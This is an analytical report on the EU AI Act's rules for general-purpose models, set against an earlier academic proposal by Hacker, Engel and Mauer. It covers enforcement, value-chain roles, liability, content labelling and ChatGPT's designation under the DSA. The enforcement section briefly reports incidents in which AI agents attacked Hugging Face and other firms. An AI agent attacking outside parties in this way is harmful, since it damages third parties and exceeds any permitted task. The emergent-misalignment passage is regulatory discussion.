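When the final text became available in January 2024, Hacker concluded that it was better to have the Act than not, but he thought its rules for models were too weak. He wanted mandatory red teaming for every model and an upper tier starting at 10^24 operations, a tenth of the adopted figure. He was also open to limits on the open release of powerful models.

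Hacker had given his reasons a month earlier on Verfassungsblog (2023). He called the lack of a safety framework for all foundation models the Act's "first glaring omission", and listed cybersecurity, red teaming against illegal content and content moderation as missing. He described self-regulation in this field as "both inefficient and dangerous". The paper's May 2023 minimum standards had included cybersecurity and content moderation, so he was partly complaining that the Act had not followed the paper.

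The lower threshold of 10^24 operations fits fairly well with the earlier worry about small developers. If training at 10^25 operations costs tens of millions of euros, training at 10^24 probably costs several million, and a company that can raise that much can pay for some testing. Volunteer projects and most university groups would stay below the threshold. But computation keeps getting cheaper, so a fixed threshold covers smaller developers every year, and one set at 10^24 would have reached them sooner than one set at 10^25.

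Red teaming for all models is harder to reconcile with the worry, because it exempts no model, however small. The burden would depend on what the testing involved. A student group could run a standard set of harmful prompts in an afternoon, but it could not afford to hire specialists for weeks. In 2023 Hacker, Engel and Mauer wanted to adjust data audits to the size of the firm, and doing the same for red teaming would partly solve this problem.

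Limits on open release seem to conflict more directly with the earlier position. A ban on releasing weights would drive out every open-source developer above the threshold, whatever their budget, which is what the paper had warned against. The two positions are compatible if the danger of irreversible misuse outweighs the loss of competition, and Hacker, writing alone as he had in December, appears to have decided that it does.

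The adopted Act's treatment of open models resembles the paper's original position. It exempts providers from the documentation duties if the licence allows anyone to use, change and pass on the model and the weights are public. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. The exemption does not apply to models trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations, though the Act does not forbid releasing them openly.

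### Whether the paper influenced the Act

Some of the Act's wording closely resembles the paper's. The paper had proposed "significant generality" by April 2023, and the adopted definition uses the same phrase. Recital 99 of the Act, quoted in the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), gives "large generative AI models" as a typical example of a general-purpose AI model. That is the paper's own term, and it is less common than "foundation model" or "large language model". It is quite possible that someone who worked on the recital had read the paper.

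There is little evidence beyond this. Hacker, Engel and Mauer described parts of Parliament's draft as "in line with" their suggestions, which is a claim of agreement, not influence. Others were working on the same problem, and Hacker's testimony cites a 2022 proposal by Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez and colleagues for defining general-purpose AI. The testimony is also the best documented case of politicians hearing the argument, but they were members of the German parliament, and the German government later resisted binding rules for models that autumn.

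Smuha, in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*, attributes the rules on models to the rapid spread of generative AI, especially after the launch of ChatGPT. This is a little too simple, since the Council's ambassadors had agreed on their text before the launch, but it explains why the rules exist better than the influence of any single paper does. The upper tier, the most important part of Articles 51 to 56, also departs from what Hacker, Engel and Mauer had recommended, and any effect they had was probably on vocabulary.

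### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties on model providers have applied since 2 August 2025, but providers have until August 2027 to comply for models released before that date. The Commission could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026.

The AI Office can now demand documents, get access to a model to evaluate it, and order a company to reduce a risk. In serious cases it can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act's 7% maximum applies to banned practices. According to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, the Commission can fine a company just for refusing a request for information, wherever it has its headquarters.

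The Office prefers to start with a "technical compliance dialogue" rather than fines, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It discusses its concerns with the company and may turn to its formal powers if the dialogue fails. This is probably sensible for a small office. Stan's report on the start of enforcement put the team at 36, and a single evaluation of a frontier model could keep several of them busy for weeks. The Office can commission independent experts to help, but someone still has to judge their findings and defend a decision in court.

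Its first test concerns incidents in which AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and three other firms, as Stanciuc reports. The Commission requested information in October but had not opened a formal investigation by 6 December.

The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, so a company could argue that it has no duties yet for a model it is still testing. However, Article 55 requires providers to assess systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development", which would mean little if the duty began only at release. The Commission's guidelines support applying the duty before release, since they count a model's life from the start of its main training run. But the guidelines do not bind the EU's Court of Justice, which would make the final decision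 if a company challenged a fine.

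## Who answers for uses and outputs: the proposal and the adopted Act

Hacker, Engel and Mauer wanted most duties to fall on whoever puts a model to use, so in the 5 April version of *Regulating ChatGPT and other Large Generative AI Models* they name the people and firms along the AI value chain, extending a list by the legal scholar Lilian Edwards.

| Role in the paper | Activity | Nearest role in the adopted Act |
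|---|---|---|
| Developer | Creates and pre-trains the model | Provider of a general-purpose AI model |
| Deployer | Fine-tunes the model for a use | Usually the provider of an AI system |
| Professional user | Generates output for work or study | Deployer |
| Non-professional user | Generates output in private life | None, since the Act puts no duties on private use |
| Recipient | Receives output that someone else generated | Affected person |

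The term most likely to confuse readers is "deployer", which means different things in the paper and the Act. Hacker, Engel and Mauer ask lawmakers to focus on "deployers and users", who are roughly the Act's providers of AI systems and deployers, respectively.

The Act also distinguishes more sharply between a model and the system built on it. Under the European Commission's guidelines (2025), the company that first supplies a model in the EU is the model's provider, and a company that builds the model into a product may be the system's provider. A company that does both, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, has both sets of duties.

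### One recruitment tool under both schemes

Suppose a software firm takes a large developer's language model, fine-tunes it on old job applications and sells it as a tool for ranking applicants. An employer buys the tool and uses it to fill a vacancy.

Hacker, Engel and Mauer would have required the software firm and the employer to comply with the high-risk rules, including those on risk management. The developer would have had to audit its training data for bias and help the other two comply, but it would not have had to study the risks of recruitment. They don't explain in detail how the firm and the employer should divide the work.

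In this case, the Act comes close to what the paper proposed. The software firm is the provider of a high-risk system, so it has all the high-risk duties, including the conformity assessment. The employer has lighter duties under Article 26. It must follow the instructions, have a competent person oversee the tool, keep the logs for at least six months and tell applicants that it is using the tool. An ordinary private employer does not have to assess the impact on fundamental rights, a duty that Hacker, Engel and Mauer had objected to. Article 27 mostly limits that duty to public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and lenders and insurers.

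If the employer skips the software firm and has its personnel department run a few candidates through ChatGPT, the employer becomes the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25(1)(c), because it has changed the system's purpose. Hacker and Holweg point this out in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, an article published online in December 2025. The rule applies even if someone checks the result by hand and the rest of the process involves no AI. Hacker and Holweg think companies can easily avoid this if their staff know which uses are high-risk. That is probably true, but a personnel department could hardly complete a conformity assessment for ChatGPT, so in practice the rule works more like a ban on improvised screening.

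OpenAI would normally have to give this employer information and technical help. Article 25(2) lifts the obligation if the original provider has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. Article 4c of the Council's draft had a similar exemption, but only if the provider acted in good faith. Article 25(2) has no such condition, so the standard disclaimer that the Ada Lovelace Institute feared is more useful to a developer under the final Act than it would have been under the Council's draft.

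None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to apply in August 2026 to uses such as recruitment, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law of July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027. They will apply to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028. The duties on model developers have applied since August 2025. The EU has therefore started with the duties that Hacker, Engel and Mauer wanted to keep light and delayed those they wanted to be the main focus of regulation. In December 2026, the employer in the example must comply with data protection and discrimination law, but not with the Act's high-risk duties.

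### Making the developer cooperate

A software firm that builds on another company's model can't meet its duties without some information about that model. The developer may refuse to share it, citing trade secrets, and the refusal may be reasonable because the firm could later become a competitor. The Council's draft required providers to cooperate, but Hacker, Engel and Mauer thought this requirement needed much more detail to work.

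They borrowed the details from pre-trial discovery, the American procedure by which parties to a lawsuit obtain documents from each other. A developer that had authorised a use would have to cooperate, but could first ask the customer to sign confidentiality and non-compete agreements. If that was not enough, a court could issue a protective order exempting certain secrets from disclosure or allowing access only on conditions, with penalties for breaking them. In difficult cases, the court could appoint a special master, a neutral person who examines the material and decides what the other side needs to see.

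The Act makes cooperation compulsory but does not provide a role for the courts. Under Article 53(1)(b), a model's developer must prepare documentation for firms that build on the model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the developer must provide this documentation without being asked, and it covers the model's intended tasks, its technical requirements, and the type, origin and curation of its training data. Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on what information, access and help the provider will get. Both articles protect trade secrets, but neither specifies who decides what counts as a trade secret.

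For the recruitment tool, the documentation might show that the developer trained the model on filtered web pages, but not that the model marks down applicants with foreign names. The firm could argue that this bias is one of the "limitations" that Article 53 requires the developer to explain. If the developer disagreed, the firm could complain to the AI Office under Article 89. This would be cheaper than going to court, but the AI Office is small, and the firm may need an answer before it can sell its product. The terms of a written agreement also depend on bargaining power, and a company of twenty people has little when dealing with a developer with millions of customers. The Act lets the AI Office recommend model contract terms, but these are voluntary.

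The scholars' procedure has its own weakness because it relies on litigation, which is slow and expensive. It might have worked well to stop competitors from abusing access, as intended, but a small firm may not have been able to afford to obtain a protective order against a large developer's lawyers.

### Who pays for the harm

Hacker, Engel and Mauer also wanted the firms in the chain to share liability, on the model of Article 26 of the GDPR. Under that article, organisations that jointly decide how to use personal data can divide their duties by agreement and must disclose its main terms, but an injured person can still claim full compensation from any of them. The scholars would end a developer's liability where its influence over the model ends, and hold only the user liable beyond that point.

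The AI Act contains no such rule, because it deals with fines and market supervision and leaves compensation to other laws. In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have helped victims obtain evidence about high-risk systems and prove that a breach of duty had caused their loss. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Hacker, Engel and Mauer had warned that the directive would expose developers to considerable liability if the AI Act's duties were impossible to meet, but they also took the directive's rules on evidence as a model for cooperation between firms.

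The revised Product Liability Directive of 2024 remains, and it covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim all of it from any one of them, much as Hacker, Engel and Mauer proposed. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence while protecting its trade secrets. Some of the paper's proposals have therefore become law for injured people suing companies, but not for companies that need information from each other.

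This does little for a job applicant whom the tool has unfairly ranked last. The directive provides compensation for death, injury, property damage and loss of data, but according to a recital, discrimination alone does not trigger liability. The applicant has to rely on discrimination law, which means suing the employer first.

Hacker, Engel and Mauer thought discrimination law might also apply further up the chain. The EU's Court of Justice has applied it to public statements that an employer would not hire people of a certain origin or sexual orientation, even though no particular applicant had been turned away. The statements' link to actual hiring only had to be more than hypothetical. By the same reasoning, the three argued, the law can apply when someone trains a model specifically for recruitment. This argument fits the software firm well, but the original developer less so. They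 suggested, however, that offering a model to other firms might count as a publicly available service, which discrimination law also covers. They would have treated markedly worse performance for a protected group as initial evidence of discrimination.

The applicant's lawyer would still have to find out whether the bias came from the original model or from the fine-tuning. Hacker and Holweg recommend keeping an unmodified copy of the model for this purpose. If the original ranks the same applications fairly in a test, the fault probably lies with the firm that fine-tuned it.

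### When a fine-tuner becomes a model provider

Because the software firm has changed the model, it might also have the duties of a model provider. The Act barely addresses this. Article 25 deals with changes to high-risk systems, and only a recital suggests that the duties of someone who fine-tunes a model are limited to the change.

The European Commission filled the gap with guidelines under which a firm becomes the provider of a modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into training the original. It expects this to happen only in exceptional circumstances, and even then the firm has to document only its changes and the new training data.

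The threshold is high. The 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier example took about 6.3 × 10^24 operations to train, so the threshold is a third of that, or 2.1 × 10^24. If the software firm trains all the parameters on a million job applications of 1,000 tokens each and goes through them three times, it processes 3 billion tokens. This takes 6 × 70 billion × 3 billion, or about 1.3 × 10^21 operations, which is about 1,700 times less than the threshold. To cross it, the firm would have to train on 5 trillion tokens, far more than all the job applications it could collect.

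Often the firm won't know how much computation the developer used. If it can't estimate the figure either, according to the law firm Freshfields, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for any other. The second threshold, about 3.3 × 10^22, is still some 26 times more than the recruitment tool needed. But it is far below the 2.1 × 10^24 that would apply if the developer had published its figure, so a customer can become a provider sooner when the developer keeps that figure secret.

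Hacker and Holweg, responding to an earlier draft of the guidelines with the same one-third rule, accept the threshold but do not think it is enough. A small amount of training can change a model's behaviour drastically, sometimes in ways that have little to do with the training data, which is known as emergent misalignment. In their example, an organisation fine-tunes one of the most capable models on hate speech from the forum 4chan. The original developer did not make the change and may not know about it. The fine-tuning falls far below the threshold, and being hateful does not in itself make a chatbot a high-risk system, so nobody has to assess the new risk.

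Hacker and Holweg would therefore add a structured check, which they call consequence scanning, for major risks that a modification might introduce. Fine-tuning on well-chosen industrial data would usually pass. The 4chan hate bot would fail because the danger is obvious from its data, and its maker would become a provider regardless of the computation used. They consider this a moderate burden, lighter than full testing of every modified model. The check seems less suited to emergent misalignment, which is unexpected by nature. A firm may find it only by running the tests that Hacker and Holweg want to spare it.

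The test makes little difference for the recruitment tool, because its maker is already the provider of a high-risk system. It matters most for chatbots and other products outside the high-risk list.

### Labelling generated content

Hacker, Engel and Mauer wanted professional users, but not private ones, to disclose which parts of their published content came from a generative model. If Adidas designed a shirt with Stable Diffusion, it would have to tell its customers. They admitted that disclosure might have limited value in sales, but thought it crucial in journalism, research and education, where readers could take it as a warning to check the facts. They proposed starting with a general duty and narrowing it once there was evidence about how people reacted.

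Article 50 of the Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, is narrower. It requires professional deployers to disclose deepfakes, meaning realistic images, audio or video that falsely appear authentic, and to label AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public about matters of public interest. So Adidas would not have to label its shirt. Private users are exempt here too.

The duty to label generated text does not apply if a human has reviewed the text and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for it. Parliament's plan of February 2023 had almost the same exception, but it works better in the adopted Act because the publisher who decides whether to review a text must also label it. Hacker, Engel and Mauer's worry about malicious reviewers still applies, since a propagandist can approve his own generated articles and publish them without a label. The exception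 also covers most newspapers, so readers of journalism will see fewer labels than the scholars intended.

Hacker, Engel and Mauer expected malicious users to ignore any labelling rule, but thought authorities could then at least fine them for that, much as American prosecutors convicted Al Capone of tax evasion. They also wanted technical support such as watermarks. The Act adopts this idea in Article 50(2), which requires providers of generative systems to mark output in a machine-readable way. This is probably more useful than a duty on users, because the output is marked even if the user doesn't want it to be. However, people can remove some marks and change open models to leave them out.

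### Content moderation and the Digital Services Act

Hacker, Engel and Mauer considered harmful output a more pressing problem than the AI Act's risk rules. They cited an experiment in which researchers used ChatGPT to produce an entire hate campaign and the code to spread it. They concluded that the Digital Services Act, the obvious law to apply, did not cover chatbots.

Their argument depends on the DSA's definition of an intermediary service, which covers services that transmit information, store it temporarily, or host it. A chatbot does neither of the first two. A hosting service stores information that its users provide, but a chatbot's user provides only a prompt, and the model produces the text. The Court of Justice had also held in L'Oréal v eBay that a platform can lose its protection as a host if it actively helps to promote what its users post. Hacker, Engel and Mauer reasoned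 that if promoting users' content is too active a role for a host, writing the content must be too.

The DSA applies when someone posts generated text on a social network. Hacker, Engel and Mauer thought its rules often took effect too late, because people copy and forward harmful posts before a platform removes them. Most of the DSA's platform rules also do not cover closed groups on WhatsApp and Telegram.

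They proposed applying some of these rules to the models themselves. Any user could report a harmful output. Trusted flaggers, who might be charities, volunteer programmers or other individuals registered with an authority, would also test prompts to see what a model would produce. They would send the prompt and the output to a contact point, which would pass them on to the developer or the firm that had adapted the model. Engineers there would have to respond, giving priority to trusted flaggers, by changing the system or blocking the output so that the prompt no longer worked. The largest models would also need audits and a wider system of risk management. Hacker repeated the call for notice and action in his testimony to the Bundestag because he found Parliament's rule against illegal output too vague.

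The proposed notice-and-action scheme would give outsiders a way to get a fault fixed without suing anyone. But such schemes work best for posts, which a platform can delete. A chatbot's output has no fixed location, and the same prompt may produce a different answer the next time. Engineers who block one wording may miss many others, which Hacker, Engel and Mauer partly recognised when they asked engineers to look for easy workarounds too. The scheme would fail almost completely for downloaded models, because the developer can no longer change users' copies.

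The adopted Act contains neither notice and action for generated content nor trusted flaggers. The closest equivalent is in the Code of Practice, whose signatories agree to accept complaints from copyright holders. Hacker, Engel and Mauer would also have required every user, including private ones, to watch for flagrantly harmful output and report it to the developer. The Act imposes a comparable duty only on professional deployers of high-risk systems.

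### ChatGPT as a search engine

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the DSA, making it the first AI chatbot in the law's strictest tier (The Straits Times, *ChatGPT becomes first AI chatbot to face tougher EU rules*, 2026). The threshold for that tier is 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI has until January 2027 to begin assessing and reducing systemic risks, including those to elections, minors and mental health (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*).

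This disproves the broad claim that the DSA does not apply to generative models, at least for models that search the web. Hacker, Engel and Mauer examined three kinds of intermediary but overlooked search engines, which the DSA defines separately. Their conclusion was more reasonable for the ChatGPT of early 2023, which mostly answered from its training. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) recall that they proposed the search-engine route in 2023, when ChatGPT was about to gain access to the web.

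The Commission's designation of ChatGPT as a search engine supports Hacker, Engel and Mauer's narrower point about hosting. Stan (2026) argues in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* that calling ChatGPT a platform would have implied that a chatbot's output is other people's content, and might have given OpenAI the protection from liability that hosts enjoy. The Commission avoided that implication, which Hacker, Engel and Mauer had also rejected.

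It is unclear how much of ChatGPT the DSA designation covers. The designation is based on the search function's 159.1 million EU users, who are only some of ChatGPT's users. Stan, citing Politico, reports that asking for the names of local election candidates should fall under the DSA, while a conversation about whom to vote for may not. But Vermeulen and Lemoine note that the decision does not appear to separate ChatGPT's functions, and that the DSA requires OpenAI to assess "related systems", which could include the chat function.

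Even on the widest reading, ChatGPT's new status achieves only part of what Hacker, Engel and Mauer wanted. OpenAI must submit to audits, manage systemic risks and give researchers access to data. The DSA's notice-and-action rules apply to hosting services and its trusted-flagger rules to online platforms, so neither set of rules applies to a search engine as such. A user who gets a defamatory answer from ChatGPT still has no right under the DSA to have OpenAI review it.

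Hacker, Engel and Mauer foresaw that companies would build generative models into search engines, and that the DSA would then technically apply but need updating. Google's search engine was already subject to the DSA's strictest tier of rules when it began to show AI Overviews, which are generated summaries above the search results. According to Vermeulen and Lemoine, the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch is using the DSA's data access rules to investigate whether these summaries harm media pluralism by drawing readers away from news sites.

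Other DSA duties fit a chatbot badly. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part*, discusses Article 38, which entitles users to recommendations not based on a profile of them. A social network can comply by offering a chronological feed. OpenAI could let users switch off ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations, but a person may reveal a job, an illness and a political opinion in a single conversation, and the chatbot will use all of them to generate its next answer.
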